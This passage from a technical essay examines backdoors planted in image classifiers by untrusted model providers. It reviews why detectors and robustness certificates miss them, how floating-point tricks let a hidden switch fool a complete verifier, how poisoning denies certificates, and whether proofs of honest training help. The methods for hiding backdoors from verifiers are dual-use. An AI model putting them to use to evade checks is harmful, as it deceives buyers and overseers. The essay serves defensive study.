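They report that no defence neutralised the backdoor without making the model unusable, but some of their own results are evidence against this. For ResNet-18 and the change from lymphocytes to debris, clipping, which limits the size of the largest weights, lowered the trigger's success rate from 88% to 35%, not far above the clean model's 27%. Accuracy fell only from 87% to 84%. In another blood-cell case, clipping cut the success rate from 90% to 54%, compared with 49% on the clean model, and accuracy fell by one point. In most of the other cases, the trigger either remained much more effective than on a clean model or had already worked well on the clean model.

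### Would these attacks work on an adversarially trained model?

Neither May 2026 paper tested an adversarially trained network or reported robust accuracy before or after the attack. There are reasons to expect that the attack would lower robust accuracy, and reasons to expect that it would not.

Both attacks work only if a small change to the picture causes a large change in the network's internal signals. Adversarial training tends to make this harder, at least for changes within the budget that affect the answer. Choudhary and colleagues note that a weaker response to the trigger requires larger changes to the weights, which are likely to reduce accuracy and be easier to notice. Editing the final layers could also lower the AutoAttack score, and a buyer who knew what score to expect would notice.

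However, Choudhary and colleagues allowed triggers to change each colour value by up to 24/255, three times the usual adversarial training budget of 8/255. Training at 8/255 does not guarantee robustness to changes that large. The signature backdoor does not have this limitation, because it works with any trained classifier.

### What current detectors catch

Most detectors for finished models try to reconstruct the trigger. Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest change that makes the model assign each label to pictures, and flags the model if one label needs an unusually small change. FeatureRE runs a similar search on the network's internal signals, and UNICORN combines both approaches.

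Choudhary and colleagues ran all three detectors on ten backdoored models and ten noisy references for each of their nine combinations of network and data. They measured a detector's advantage as the absolute difference between its alarm rates on the two groups, which averaged 0.14 for Neural Cleanse, 0.01 for FeatureRE and 0.21 for UNICORN. With only ten models in each group, a detector whose true alarm rate was 30% on both would show an average difference of about 0.16 by chance, so the Neural Cleanse result is no better than guessing. FeatureRE usually flagged every model or none. UNICORN did better in some cases, such as on traffic signs, where it flagged five of the ten backdoored ViTs and none of the references.

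None of the three detectors tests for the kind of pattern this attack leaves in the weights. Choudhary and colleagues argue that a detector designed for their attack would also fail, because their theorem covers every efficient test. But the signals they tested are far stronger than the theorem allows, so the theorem does not show that such a detector would fail on them, and they did not try one.

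Eggen and colleagues tried Neural Cleanse on all 16 of their cases, and it never identified the target label. They also tried SmoothInv, which reconstructs a trigger from noisy copies of a single picture. It found effective triggers for many labels, so it did not reliably identify the attacker's target label.

These failures are less surprising in light of a November 2025 review of how researchers test backdoor defences. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, examined 183 papers from leading security and machine-learning conferences. They found that:

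- more than 73% of the defences had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet;
- the five most common test attacks all dated from 2021 or earlier, and most used visible triggers and false labels;
- only about 58% of the papers considered an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack around it;
- only nine papers measured how well the attack was hidden;
- about 5% reported how long the defence took to run.

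Many papers also left out how the defence affects a model without a backdoor. A buyer needs to know this because most of the models he checks may be clean.

Abad and colleagues then tested 15 defences themselves, in more than 3,000 experiments with five attacks and four types of network. Results on simple data often did not carry over to harder data. On ImageNet, only one defence, Metasift, kept accuracy high (roughly 66% to 80%) while cutting the attack's success rate to about 1% or less. But on CIFAR-100, models defended with Metasift averaged 12.6% accuracy even when the training data contained no poison. BadExpert kept 82.4% accuracy in the same test, but when 20% of the data was poisoned, the backdoor still worked 98.7% of the time.

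A separate test ran three detectors, Neural Cleanse, UNICORN and the newer BAN, on ten poisoned models. The detectors caught successful backdoors from AdvDoor and from BadNets, the classic patch attack of 2017. They missed successful backdoors from Narcissus, which leaves every training label correct. On average, detection worked slightly better on ResNet-18 than on other networks, and ResNets are the networks researchers most often use to develop defences.

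Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings, and they acknowledge that some defences might perform better with careful tuning. All five of their attacks poison the training data, so the results do not measure how well a detector finds changes a provider makes directly to the weights.

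## Can a robustness certificate rule out a backdoor?

A sound certificate at an input rules out any backdoor that changes the answer there by altering the input within the certified radius. "Sound" means that the method never certifies an input that has an adversarial example within that radius. The proof covers every change of that size, so a secret key gives its holder no advantage, however well cryptography hides the backdoor. But current methods work only on fairly small networks, usually ones trained to be certified, and most adversarially trained networks are too large. Certificates can also be wrong in practice because many verifiers ignore rounding errors.

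### How a verifier bounds a network's output

A verifier is a program that tries to prove robustness from a network's weights. For an input with a given label, it examines the gap between that label's score and each other score. If every gap stays above zero under all allowed changes to the input, the network's answer cannot change. The verifier calculates a value that each gap cannot fall below, whereas an attack such as PGD searches for a change that makes a gap small.

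Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the simplest way to do this. It starts with the range of values that each input coordinate can take, then works out the range of each unit's output, one layer at a time. Take a network with two inputs and two hidden ReLU units:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), score = h₁ − h₂.

The label is positive if the score is above zero. For the input (0.5, 0.3), the hidden units output 0.8 and 0.2, so the score is 0.6.

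With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.4. Then h₁ lies between 0.6 and 1.0, and h₂ between 0 and 0.4. The score is at least the lowest h₁ minus the highest h₂, which is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. This lower bound is positive, so the verifier certifies the input.

With a budget of 0.2, h₁ can fall to 0.4 and h₂ can rise to 0.6, so the bound is −0.2 and IBP gives no certificate. Yet the input is robust, because the lowest score any allowed change can produce is 0.2. IBP combines the lowest h₁, which requires x₁ = 0.3, with the highest h₂, which requires x₁ = 0.7, and no single input has both. In a deep network, such errors can build up from layer to layer.

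### Tighter bounds and exact answers

Linear relaxation keeps track of how each unit depends on the inputs. It replaces each ReLU with a straight line above it and another below it. In the example with a budget of 0.2, the input to the second unit, z = x₁ − x₂, lies between −0.2 and 0.6. Over that range, ReLU(z) never rises above the line 0.75z + 0.15. The first unit's input is always positive, so h₁ is exactly x₁ + x₂. Therefore

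score ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − 0.75(x₁ − x₂) − 0.15 = 0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ − 0.15.

The right-hand side is lowest at x₁ = 0.3 and x₂ = 0.1, where it equals 0.1, so this method certifies the input that IBP could not. But at a budget of 0.25 its lower bound is −0.05, although the true lowest score is 0.1. IBP and linear relaxation are both incomplete, meaning they can fail to certify a robust input.

A complete verifier can find the exact answer, if it has enough time, by splitting the problem according to whether each undecided ReLU is on or off. In the example with a budget of 0.2, only the second unit is undecided. When it is on, the score is 2x₂, which is at least 0.2. When it is off, x₁ is no greater than x₂ and the score is x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.6. The exact minimum score is therefore 0.2.

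With k undecided units there can be 2ᵏ cases, or more than a billion for 30 units. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, note that the exact problem is NP-hard, so nobody expects an algorithm that is fast on every network. The leading verifiers split on one unit at a time and use linear bounds to discard groups of cases that the bounds prove safe.

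### Training a network that a verifier can handle

Adversarial training reduces only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, while certified training reduces an upper bound, usually one computed by interval bound propagation (IBP). As a result, the network learns weights that keep the bounds tight enough to prove robustness.

In *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021) compared the two on MNIST with small four-layer networks. They trained a separate network for each budget and used linear relaxation to find the share of test images on which the network's answer provably could not change.

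| Training | Average accuracy | Certified at 0.01 | Certified at 0.03 | Certified at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.3% | 97.2% | 51.9% | 3.5% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 98.7% | 97.8% | 70.4% | 10.9% |
| Certified | 98.8% | 98.3% | 96.4% | 94.8% |

Most images outside the 10.9% probably lack certificates because the bounds are loose, not because attackers could fool the adversarially trained network on them. Wong and colleagues calculated an exact robust accuracy of 96.7% for another small PGD-trained digit classifier at twice that budget.

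On MNIST, certified training did not reduce accuracy. On traffic signs, the certified networks of Lorenz and colleagues labelled 90.0% of images correctly, compared with 93.6% for the adversarially trained ones. At a budget of 0.01, the verifier certified 73.4% of images for the certified networks and 40.1% for the adversarially trained ones.

Surprisingly, training with tighter bounds than IBP usually gives worse results. Melis and colleagues cite earlier work that blames the harder optimisation problem that tighter bounds create. Recent methods therefore mix IBP with adversarial training. In Melis and colleagues' own method, AD-CERT, an adversarially trained teacher network guides the network that the buyer will use. The training loss is

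(1 − α) · D + α · L_IBP,

where D measures the difference between the teacher's output on the original image and the new network's output on an attacked copy, L_IBP is the IBP upper bound on the loss, and α sets the balance. The teacher plays no part in the proof, so an error in the teacher cannot make a certificate false.

### How much can verifiers certify?

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model labels correctly and a verifier certifies. For any one model,

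certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ measured robust accuracy.

Better verifiers raise the first figure, while better attacks lower the last. On CIFAR-10, published certified figures remain far below the best measured ones. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) describes HyCAS, which is among the most recent methods, and reports 85.4% accuracy on unaltered images. Certified accuracy is 44.3% at a radius of 0.75 and falls to 12.5% at a radius of 2. The certificates use random noise, and their radius is not a limit on each colour value. The table lists HyCAS alongside the RobustBench leader and a small network from 2020.

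| CIFAR-10 model | Budget or radius | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RobustBench leader | 8/255 per colour value | 73.71% measured |
| Small network, complete verifier (2020) | 2/255 per colour value | 44.73% certified |
| HyCAS (2026) | 0.75, a different kind of radius | 44.3% certified |

The rows use different models and budgets, so the gaps between them do not measure how much requiring a proof lowers the figure. But the small network's certified figure is much lower than the leader's measured one, even though the small network's budget is only a quarter as large.

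The best certified results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 come from Lipschitz networks, according to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026). Their design limits how fast the output can change as the input changes, which makes certification simple. For example, if a change of size r can move each label score by at most r, and the top score leads the next by 0.1, no change smaller than 0.05 can alter the answer. However, this design also restricts which networks a provider can use.

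Network size severely limits the other methods. The usual test network, which Melis and colleagues also used, has seven layers. The small network in the table has four layers and fewer than 250,000 weights, while the largest network in Bartoldson and colleagues' scaling study had 316 million weights. Lorenz and colleagues also adversarially trained a network with six convolutional layers on traffic signs, at a budget of 0.01, or about 2.5/255. Their verifier certified none of the test images at that budget, 20% at 0.005 and 50% at 0.003.

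### Certificates and undetectable backdoors

Goldwasser and colleagues described undetectable backdoors as a major obstacle to certifying robustness, but verifiers do certify some networks. The definitions imply that both can be true.

Let γ be the largest input change that the backdoor needs, and let C be an efficient, sound certifier that uses a model's weights. Given an input, C either proves that no change up to γ alters the model's answer or returns no proof. Suppose C returns a proof with probability p on an honestly trained model and a random test input. A buyer can test for a backdoor by running C on one random input and flagging the model if C returns no proof.

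On an honest model, the test raises the alarm with probability 1 − p. On a backdoored model it always does, because the key-holder can change the answer on every input within γ, so no true proof exists. The test's advantage is therefore

1 − (1 − p) = p.

White-box undetectability requires every efficient test to have a negligible advantage, so p must be negligible. A provider can therefore hide a backdoor of size γ from a buyer who has the weights only if every efficient, sound certifier has a negligible probability of certifying the honest models at that radius.

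If honest models usually receive certificates on half of all inputs, a buyer could test a model on 20 inputs. A backdoored model would receive no certificates, while an honest model would have about a one in a million chance of receiving none if the results on different inputs were independent.

The argument relies on the backdoor working on every input. A provider could plant one that works on only 30% of inputs, and the verifier could still certify up to 70%. If honest models usually reach only 60%, the buyer would notice nothing unusual. The certificates would still be true, but the backdoor could work on inputs they don't cover.

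The signature backdoor's proof covers only buyers who query the model, so the backdoor does not contradict the deduction. If a provider added the signature checker to a network that was easy to certify, a sound verifier could not certify any input at the backdoor's radius, and certified accuracy would fall to zero. A complete verifier might never finish, because on an input where the original network was robust, it could finish only by finding a counterexample containing a forged signature.

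The random-features network fits too, because even its honest version is not robust at the key's radius, so no sound method could certify it. For the obfuscated models of Kalavasis and colleagues, the deduction implies that even if a verifier could certify the original network at the backdoor's radius, no efficient certifier could do so from the obfuscated version alone. An honest provider might still be able to supply a proof that the buyer could check but not find, while a dishonest provider would have no valid proof to supply.

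A robustness certificate cannot rule out two kinds of backdoor. The first leaves the model's answer unchanged, as the planted vector of Bogdanov and colleagues does, and a certificate guarantees only that the answer won't change. The second uses a trigger larger than the certified radius. Choudhary and colleagues allowed changes of up to 24/255, so a certificate at 8/255 would not exclude all of their triggers.

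If a verifier fails to certify a typical large adversarially trained network, the buyer learns little, because the verifier would probably also fail on an honestly trained one. The failure also doesn't prove that a provider can hide a backdoor in the weights, since a better certifier may exist and another kind of test may still find a backdoor. A buyer who wants a certificate's protection has to order a network built so that a verifier can certify it, and usually has to accept lower accuracy.

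### When the proof uses the wrong arithmetic

The deduction holds only if the certifier is sound for the network as it runs on a computer. Most verifiers assume that a network computes with exact arithmetic, but computers store numbers with limited precision. In standard double precision, 10²⁰ + 2020 − 10²⁰ gives 0 when the computer works from left to right, because 2020 is too small to change the stored value of 10²⁰. If the computer subtracts first, it gets 2020.

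Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used rounding errors against MIPVerify, a complete verifier, on honestly trained networks. They darkened an image until the verifier only just certified it, then used the verifier to find an allowed change that brought the network very close to a different answer. They then made random adjustments of around one part in five million until rounding errors changed the network's answer.

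Jia and Rinard tried 32 images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10 on five common ways of running the network's convolutions, 320 cases in all. They found adversarial examples in 82 cases, 66 of them on CIFAR-10. With the fastest but least precise method, they found adversarial examples for 25 of the 32 CIFAR-10 images. They deliberately chose images at the edge of what the verifier would certify, so these results don't mean that a quarter of all certificates are false.

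Incomplete verifiers compute loose bounds, which give them some protection from this attack. CROWN, which uses linear relaxation, certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones. That protection disappears if the attacker also chooses the weights. Jia and Rinard built a network with a unit that stays exactly at its activation threshold. CROWN proved that the unit would always be off, but rounding errors switched it on in all five implementations.

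A dishonest provider does choose the weights, and Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, used this freedom to plant a backdoor. Their switch depends on a sum of the form

ω − ω + 1, with ω = 10¹⁷.

When the network runs, it adds the 1 last and gets 1, which turns the backdoor on. The solver inside the verifier can add the numbers in another order, lose the 1 and get 0, so the verifier treats the backdoor as permanently off.

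They added the switch to an MNIST network already trained to be certifiably robust at a budget of 0.1. Raising the top left pixel above 0.05 turned the switch on and moved every predicted digit up by one, with 9 becoming 0. That pixel is black in every MNIST image, so ordinary tests never set off the backdoor. MIPVerify reported that an attacker could cause errors on 4.38% of test images, the same as for the clean network, although the true figure was 100%.

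A weight of 10¹⁷ is easy to spot, so Zombori and colleagues also replaced it with smaller weights that multiply to the same value across extra layers. With 50 layers, the weights average only about 2.2. In tests of the switch alone, this disguised version fooled the verifier at least 92% of the time at the smallest ω they tried, and every time at larger values.

Zombori and colleagues propose a defence that randomly changes every weight by up to one part in a billion. This left accuracy at 98.11% but stopped the two huge numbers from cancelling. About half the time, the change leaves the switch permanently off. Otherwise the switch still works, but the verifier can detect it, and in one such network the verifier exposed the backdoor on 98.3% of test images. The buyer should use the altered copy, so that a disabled backdoor stays disabled. Zombori and colleagues expect other numerical attacks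 to get past this defence.

A verifier that handles its own rounding errors correctly can still fail if it analyses the full-precision network and the buyer runs a slightly different version. A provider can design a network that matches the proof on one machine and swaps its labels on another, so the certificate has to cover the number format, the order of the additions and the software that the buyer will use. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting weights and signals to a coarse grid of values, so that rounding the result removes any numerical error. This makes exact verification possible, but researchers know less about how to make such networks robust.

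### Poison that takes certificates away

An attacker can also prevent the buyer from getting certificates when they are needed, without making any certificate false. Lorenz and colleagues added a white 4-by-4-pixel patch to some MNIST training images, gave those images random labels and mixed one into the training data for every hundred clean images. The network cannot learn a consistent answer for images with the patch, so its label scores tend to stay close together and the verifier cannot prove that the gap between them remains positive.

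The next table gives the share of test images that they certified at a budget of 0.02.

| Training | Clean images, poisoned network | Images with patch, clean network | Images with patch, poisoned network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.6% | 88.3% | 15.6% |
| Adversarial | 91.5% | 92.3% | 15.7% |
| Certified | 97.2% | 97.2% | 33.8% |

In a separate experiment with ordinary training, the same amount of poison reduced the share from 88.3% to 3.5%. According to the paper's abstract, 1% poisoning caused drops of up to 95 percentage points, but the paper's tables show a drop that large only when the attacker also controlled the training loss. In that case, certified robustness on images with the patch fell from 94.8% to 0.0% at a budget of 0.05, while the network still labelled 98.6% of them correctly.

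Certified training resisted the poison at larger budgets. At a budget of 0.05, the verifier still certified 93.6% of images with the patch. But averaged over the five budgets, the poisoned networks labelled only 8.8% of patched images correctly, so many of the certificates must have been for wrong labels.

A buyer who certifies only a set of test images before using the model would miss this attack, because the patch moves an image far outside the certified radius. The buyer can instead run the verifier on every incoming input. If the verifier certifies an input at radius r, tampering of size r or less could not have changed the model's answer, because any original within r of that input would have received the same one.

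If the verifier finds no proof, the system has to abstain and use a fallback, such as a human reviewer. Lorenz and colleagues write the average cost of a decision as

cost of the model + a × cost of the fallback,

where a is the share of inputs on which the system abstains. If a review costs 1,000 times as much as running the model, raising a from 5% to 95% raises the average cost from 51 to 951 times that of the model alone. An attacker who can add the trigger to many inputs could overwhelm the reviewers.

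The defences that Lorenz and colleagues tried did not solve the problem. Neural Cleanse detected nothing unusual, because this trigger does not lead to one particular label. Removing the 75% of units in one layer that were least active on clean images raised the share of images with the patch that were certified from 15.6% to 38.0%, still far below the 90.8% for clean images. Lorenz and colleagues advise system designers to plan for a fallback that can handle every input, since an attacker may be able to force every input to it.

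## Can the provider prove that it trained honestly?

A provider can prove that it followed an agreed training procedure, but cryptographic proofs are still far too slow for adversarial training of a full-size network. Having an auditor repeat the training takes much less computation than producing such a proof, but the buyer then has to trust the auditor. Either way, the buyer learns only that the weights came from a particular algorithm, data set and list of random numbers, and a provider that controls any of these can still plant a backdoor.

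These methods check how the provider made the model, because tests of the finished model can miss a backdoor. Write S for the training data and r for the random numbers. Once both are fixed, training is an ordinary computation with one correct result,

θ = Train(S, r),

where θ is the final weights. If the provider adds a signature checker or edits a layer, θ is no longer the correct result, however well the provider hides the change. The buyer could find this out by repeating the training, but a buyer with enough computers to do that would hardly need a provider.

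### Logged checkpoints

In *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021), the provider keeps a log of training. It saves the weights every k steps and records the settings, the examples in each batch and a digital fingerprint of those examples, so that it cannot swap the data later. The verifier starts from one set of saved weights, runs the next k steps and compares the result with the next saved weights.

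The recomputed weights rarely match the saved ones exactly, because rounding errors differ between computers, so the verifier accepts any result within a set distance of the saved weights. Jia and colleagues measured these differences on ResNet-20, a small image network, which they trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes over the data. After one repeated step, the weights were off by about 0.1% of the distance between two independently trained networks. After a whole repeated run, with the same starting weights and batches, they were off by about 95% of that distance, so the verifier has to compare weights at short intervals.

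To save work, the verifier repeats only the largest updates in each pass, because forged logs tend to contain big jumps. Each pass had 390 steps. If the provider saves the weights ten times per pass and the verifier checks one update per pass, the verifier repeats a tenth of the training. The provider must store 2,000 sets of weights, about 2 GB for a network of this size.

Both shortcuts can be exploited. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), who included several of the method's inventors, forged logs with little computation. A tolerance loose enough to allow for the rounding errors of honest training can also let a forged update through. A forger who knows that the verifier checks the largest updates can make those valid and fake the rest. Scaling the tolerance to the size of each update stopped every attack the team knew of, but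 they could not prove that it would stop new ones. They concluded that nobody can design a provably robust version without a better understanding of how deep networks learn.

Jia and colleagues were mainly concerned with a thief who claims to have trained a stolen model. Backdoors are harder to catch because the provider may need to cheat in only one step. If it edits the weights in one of 78,000 steps and the verifier checks 100 steps at random, the verifier has about a 0.13% chance of checking the edited step. If the provider faked a tenth of the steps, the same check would catch it more than 99.99% of the time. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes VeriML, a 2021 system in which the provider gives cryptographic proofs for the steps that the verifier picks. Those proofs are much stronger evidence about each chosen step, but the other steps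 still go unchecked.

### An auditor who repeats every step

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, removed the tolerance by making different graphics processors (GPUs) produce identical weights. The provider computes each layer in double precision and rounds the result to single precision. This usually removes the tiny differences between machines, but it fails when a value is close to the boundary between rounding up and rounding down. For example, if the provider's GPU gives 0.12500001 and the auditor's gives 0.12499999, rounding to two decimals gives 0.13 and 0.12. The provider therefore logs which way it rounded such values, and the auditor rounds them the same way.

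Because the weights now match exactly, the provider and the auditor can compare short fingerprints of them, called hashes. They arrange the hashes in a tree, where each hash summarises the two below it and the top one summarises the whole run. If the top hashes differ, they work down the tree to the first step on which they disagree. With 78,000 saved steps, finding it takes about 17 comparisons. A judge can then repeat that one step to see who is wrong.

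The method worked for every pairing of three types of GPU. Srivastava and colleagues trained ResNet-50 (23 million weights) on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 (117 million weights). Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual for the provider and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. The main drawback was storage. The compressed log for ResNet-50 took at least 91 MB per step, so the full run of about 78,000 steps would need roughly 7 terabytes. The auditor needed only about 25 of the logged choices at each step.

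At least one auditor has to be honest, and the provider has to show that auditor its weights, data and random numbers, which it may regard as trade secrets. If a dishonest provider knows which GPU the auditor uses, it can also use the log to choose the rounding direction for borderline values and keep the resulting model that suits it best. Srivastava and colleagues argue that it could not plant an arbitrary backdoor this way, because every such model still comes from the agreed data and settings. They leave a full analysis to future work, however, and 25 choices per step add up to almost two million over the ResNet-50 run.

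### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

Cryptography can remove the need for a trusted auditor. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) explains how the provider can prove that it correctly trained a committed model on a committed data set, while revealing nothing else about either. A commitment fixes the model or data without showing it. The provider expresses every operation in training as equations and proves that it knows numbers that satisfy them all. If it cheated anywhere, it would have only a negligible chance of producing a proof that the buyer accepts. The buyer still has to trust the cryptographic assumptions and the software that checks the proof.

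Training is much harder to prove than a single answer from a finished model, because it takes a long time, often uses random numbers, and builds each step on the one before (*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, 2026). Kaizen, a system built by Abbaszadeh and colleagues, combines the proofs of successive steps to keep the final proof small.

More recent systems save time by proving less. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) recommends starting with adapter fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the large base model fixed. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports proofs of such fine-tuning for language models. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves training out of the proof. The provider commits to its finished weights, an auditor then chooses test data, and the provider proves the model's score on that data.

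| Method | Model | Time | Size of proof or log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | image network, 10 million weights | 15 to 22 minutes per training step | 1.36 MB |
| Audited repetition | same training task | 6 seconds per step, including the audit | 1.2 MB per step |
| Adapter fine-tuning | language model | 17 to 31 seconds per step | 4.1 MB for a whole run |
| zkLLMPoT | language model, 13 billion weights | 131 seconds per test | not comparable |

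The first row has two times because Srivastava and colleagues put Kaizen's proving time at 22 minutes per step, while Liang and colleagues put it at about 15. The time for zkLLMPoT is the sum of the times from separate tests of the main operations.

At 17 seconds per step, proving 10,000 steps of adapter fine-tuning would take about two days, and a laptop could check the final proof in about 0.2 seconds. However, the proof does not cover the base model's training, so the base model could already contain a backdoor. Jia and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by requiring a separate log for any weights that came from earlier training.

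Liang and colleagues' proof is useful to a buyer who cannot see the weights, but it offers little protection against backdoors because the signature backdoor would leave the model's score unchanged. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* also calls this a proof of training, so a buyer who is offered a "proof of training" should ask whether it covers the training steps or only the final score.

These proofs also use different arithmetic from ordinary training. Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026) note in *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* that existing systems prove a rounded version of the computation and do not directly verify the exact result. They designed a proof in which both sides compute approximately. The verifier accepts any result very close to the exact one and almost always rejects results beyond a larger distance. The design is theoretical and would again give a provider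 some room to deviate from the exact result. For now, a buyer can avoid the mismatch by running exactly the rounded model that the proof covers.

### What the inner search adds

All these systems were built for ordinary training. Seven-step PGD training needs about eight times as much computation, and a proof has to cover the extra passes through the network, the signs of the gradients, and the projection back into the perturbation budget.

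One pass over CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images takes 3,125 steps of 16 images each. At Kaizen's 15 minutes per step, proving one pass of ordinary training would take roughly 33 days. If proving time grows in proportion to the computation, seven-step PGD would take about 260 days per pass, or 71 years for 100 passes. The record CIFAR-10 model trained on the equivalent of 10,000 passes, and proving that many would take more than 7,000 years even for a network with only 10 million weights. Using many machines could shorten the wait but would not reduce the total work.

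The provider could save most of this time by proving only that it updated the weights correctly and kept each perturbation within the budget, not how it chose the perturbations. But it could then choose zero perturbations, which would amount to ordinary training, or harmful ones, which would in effect poison the data. A safer option is to use one of the better single-step methods, which would also reduce the proving time without losing much robustness.

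Linear classifiers don't require a search for the worst perturbation, because an exact formula gives it. According to Srivastava and colleagues, a 2023 system took 72 seconds to train a linear classifier on about 262,000 records with 1,024 fields each and prove one pass over the data, with a proof of 350 MB. A bank's loan classifier could be about this size. But the buyer of a linear classifier can calculate its robustness directly from the weights, so he has little need for a proof of training.

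Audited repetition should work much better for PGD training. The provider's and the auditor's work would each grow about eightfold, in line with the training itself, and the log for ResNet-50 would grow to almost 60 terabytes. Exact matching also matters more in PGD training, because a rounding error can change the sign of a near-zero gradient and move a colour value up by 2/255 instead of down. Jia and colleagues' method would have to tolerate such differences, which would leave more room for cheating.

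### Secure hardware and joint training

Some chips, such as NVIDIA's H100 GPU, have a trusted execution environment, a protected area where the machine's owner can't see or change a running program. The chip uses a secret key to sign a statement of which program it ran, and the buyer checks the signature. The provider could run all of adversarial training there, including the search for perturbations, without turning the computation into equations.

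Srivastava and colleagues note that this slows training, and that clients lose all protection if an attacker extracts the key from even one GPU. Someone with that key could sign statements about training that never took place. The buyer therefore has to trust the chip's manufacturer and hope that no key has leaked. A dishonest provider is also well placed to attack the chip, because it has the machine in its own building.

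*Backdoors in ML* (Alam and Saalmann, 2026), a set of lecture notes from MIT, describes another option for a buyer with private data. The buyer and the provider can train the model together using secure two-party computation, which lets them compute a result without showing each other their inputs. The strongest versions prevent the provider from departing from the agreed algorithm, but they are slow and use a lot of data. Srivastava and colleagues estimated that adapting one such protocol to train GPT-2 would take about 40 times as long as their own method and use about 10,000 times as much data.

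### Who chooses the random numbers?

A perfect proof of execution would not stop the random-features backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues, because the provider tampers only with the random numbers. Testing those numbers would not help either. Jia and colleagues check whether the starting weights follow the right distribution. This can expose a provider that secretly starts from a trained network, and ResNet-20 failed the check after about seven training steps. But backdoored random features would pass it about as often as honestly generated ones.

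Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three remedies. The buyer can supply the random numbers, the provider can prove that it drew them correctly, or a group of servers can generate them jointly using a coin-flipping protocol. The protocol works if at least one server is honest.

In two-party coin flipping, the provider chooses some random bits, say 1011, and sends the buyer a commitment to them. The buyer replies with his own bits, say 0110. The provider then reveals its bits, and each final bit is 1 where the two choices differ and 0 where they agree, which gives 1101. Neither party could control the result, because the provider had to choose before it saw the buyer's bits and the buyer chose without seeing the provider's. If the provider refuses to reveal its bits, the buyer can reject the deal.

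The two sides need to agree on only a short random seed, which a standard pseudorandom generator can expand into all the random numbers that training uses. The provider should not choose the seed alone, because it could train with many seeds and deliver the model whose weaknesses are most useful to it. It would be very unlikely, though, to find a seed whose output happened to contain a planted key.

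Adversarial training uses random numbers to choose the starting perturbations, to shuffle the images, and often to crop or flip them. For CIFAR-10, the starting perturbations alone need about 154 million random numbers in each pass over the data. The proof has to show that all of these numbers came from the agreed seed.

The agreement should fix the order of the training data, because a buyer who accepts any order gives the provider a lot of freedom to shape the model. In 2021 Shumailov and colleagues showed that an attacker who changes only the order of clean training data can stop a model from learning or teach it behaviour the attacker has chosen. Srivastava and colleagues found that changing the order altered the final weights and outputs far more than switching GPUs did. The agreement should also fix when training stops, since a provider with hundreds of saved versions could deliberately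 choose a flawed one.

### Honest training on bad data

A proof of training ties the model to a particular data set, whatever that data set contains. If the provider poisons the data before committing to it, every training step can still be correct. Alam and Saalmann note that secure two-party computation has the same limit, because cryptographic methods cannot ensure that participants supply their data honestly.

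A bank that provides its own loan records can commit to them and require the proof to use that commitment. This keeps the provider from adding or changing records, although someone may have tampered with them before the bank committed to them. The buyer of a highly robust image classifier has a harder task. The record CIFAR-10 model used 300 million generated images, too many for people to inspect. If the provider makes the images, the buyer also needs evidence about the image generator and the random numbers it used.

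*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes ZkAudit, which allows some inspection of secret data. The provider commits to the data and weights, and proves that the weights came from training. Auditors can later ask the provider to compute any function of the data or weights, such as how many images contain a known trigger, and to prove the answer. But auditors have to know what to look for, and it would be hard to write a question that finds poison with correct labels and an unknown trigger.

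### Renting computers or buying expertise

Goldwasser and colleagues consider expertise a more serious obstacle than the overhead of proofs. Verifying the training run works for a buyer who only rents computing power, because that buyer can choose the network, perturbation budget, training algorithm and data, and ask for proof that the provider used them.

Many buyers also need the provider to make these choices. Srivastava and colleagues give the example of an education start-up that wants to fine-tune a language model but may lack both the computers and the expertise. A provider that writes the training program can make it plant a backdoor, for example by including a signature checker in the network's design or building the starting weights around a secret key. The provider could then give a valid proof that it ran this program exactly as written.

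The buyer could ask an independent expert to review the program, or require the provider to use a published method. Jia and colleagues require the starting weights to come from a list of publicly known methods, and a buyer could extend this rule to all of training. The provider would then be selling mostly computing power, and the buyer would lose any benefit from the provider's private methods. Goldwasser and colleagues leave checking a provider's expertise to future work.

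### What a valid proof is worth

If the buyer has chosen a sound algorithm, clean data and fair random numbers, and the provider's proof is valid, the buyer is in the same position as researchers who train their own models. A failed attack is again some evidence of robustness, but only for the exact weights that the proof covers. If the provider runs the model on its own servers, the buyer also needs proof that each answer came from those weights.

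A model with a valid proof of honest training still has all the ordinary faults of adversarial training. The record CIFAR-10 model would still get about a quarter of test images wrong under attack. A model trained with single-step attacks could lose all its robustness through catastrophic overfitting and still come with a valid proof, because the provider had followed every instruction. Choosing the random numbers honestly would keep the planted key out of a random-features network, but outsiders could still fool it just as easily.

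## Can the buyer neutralise a backdoor without finding it?

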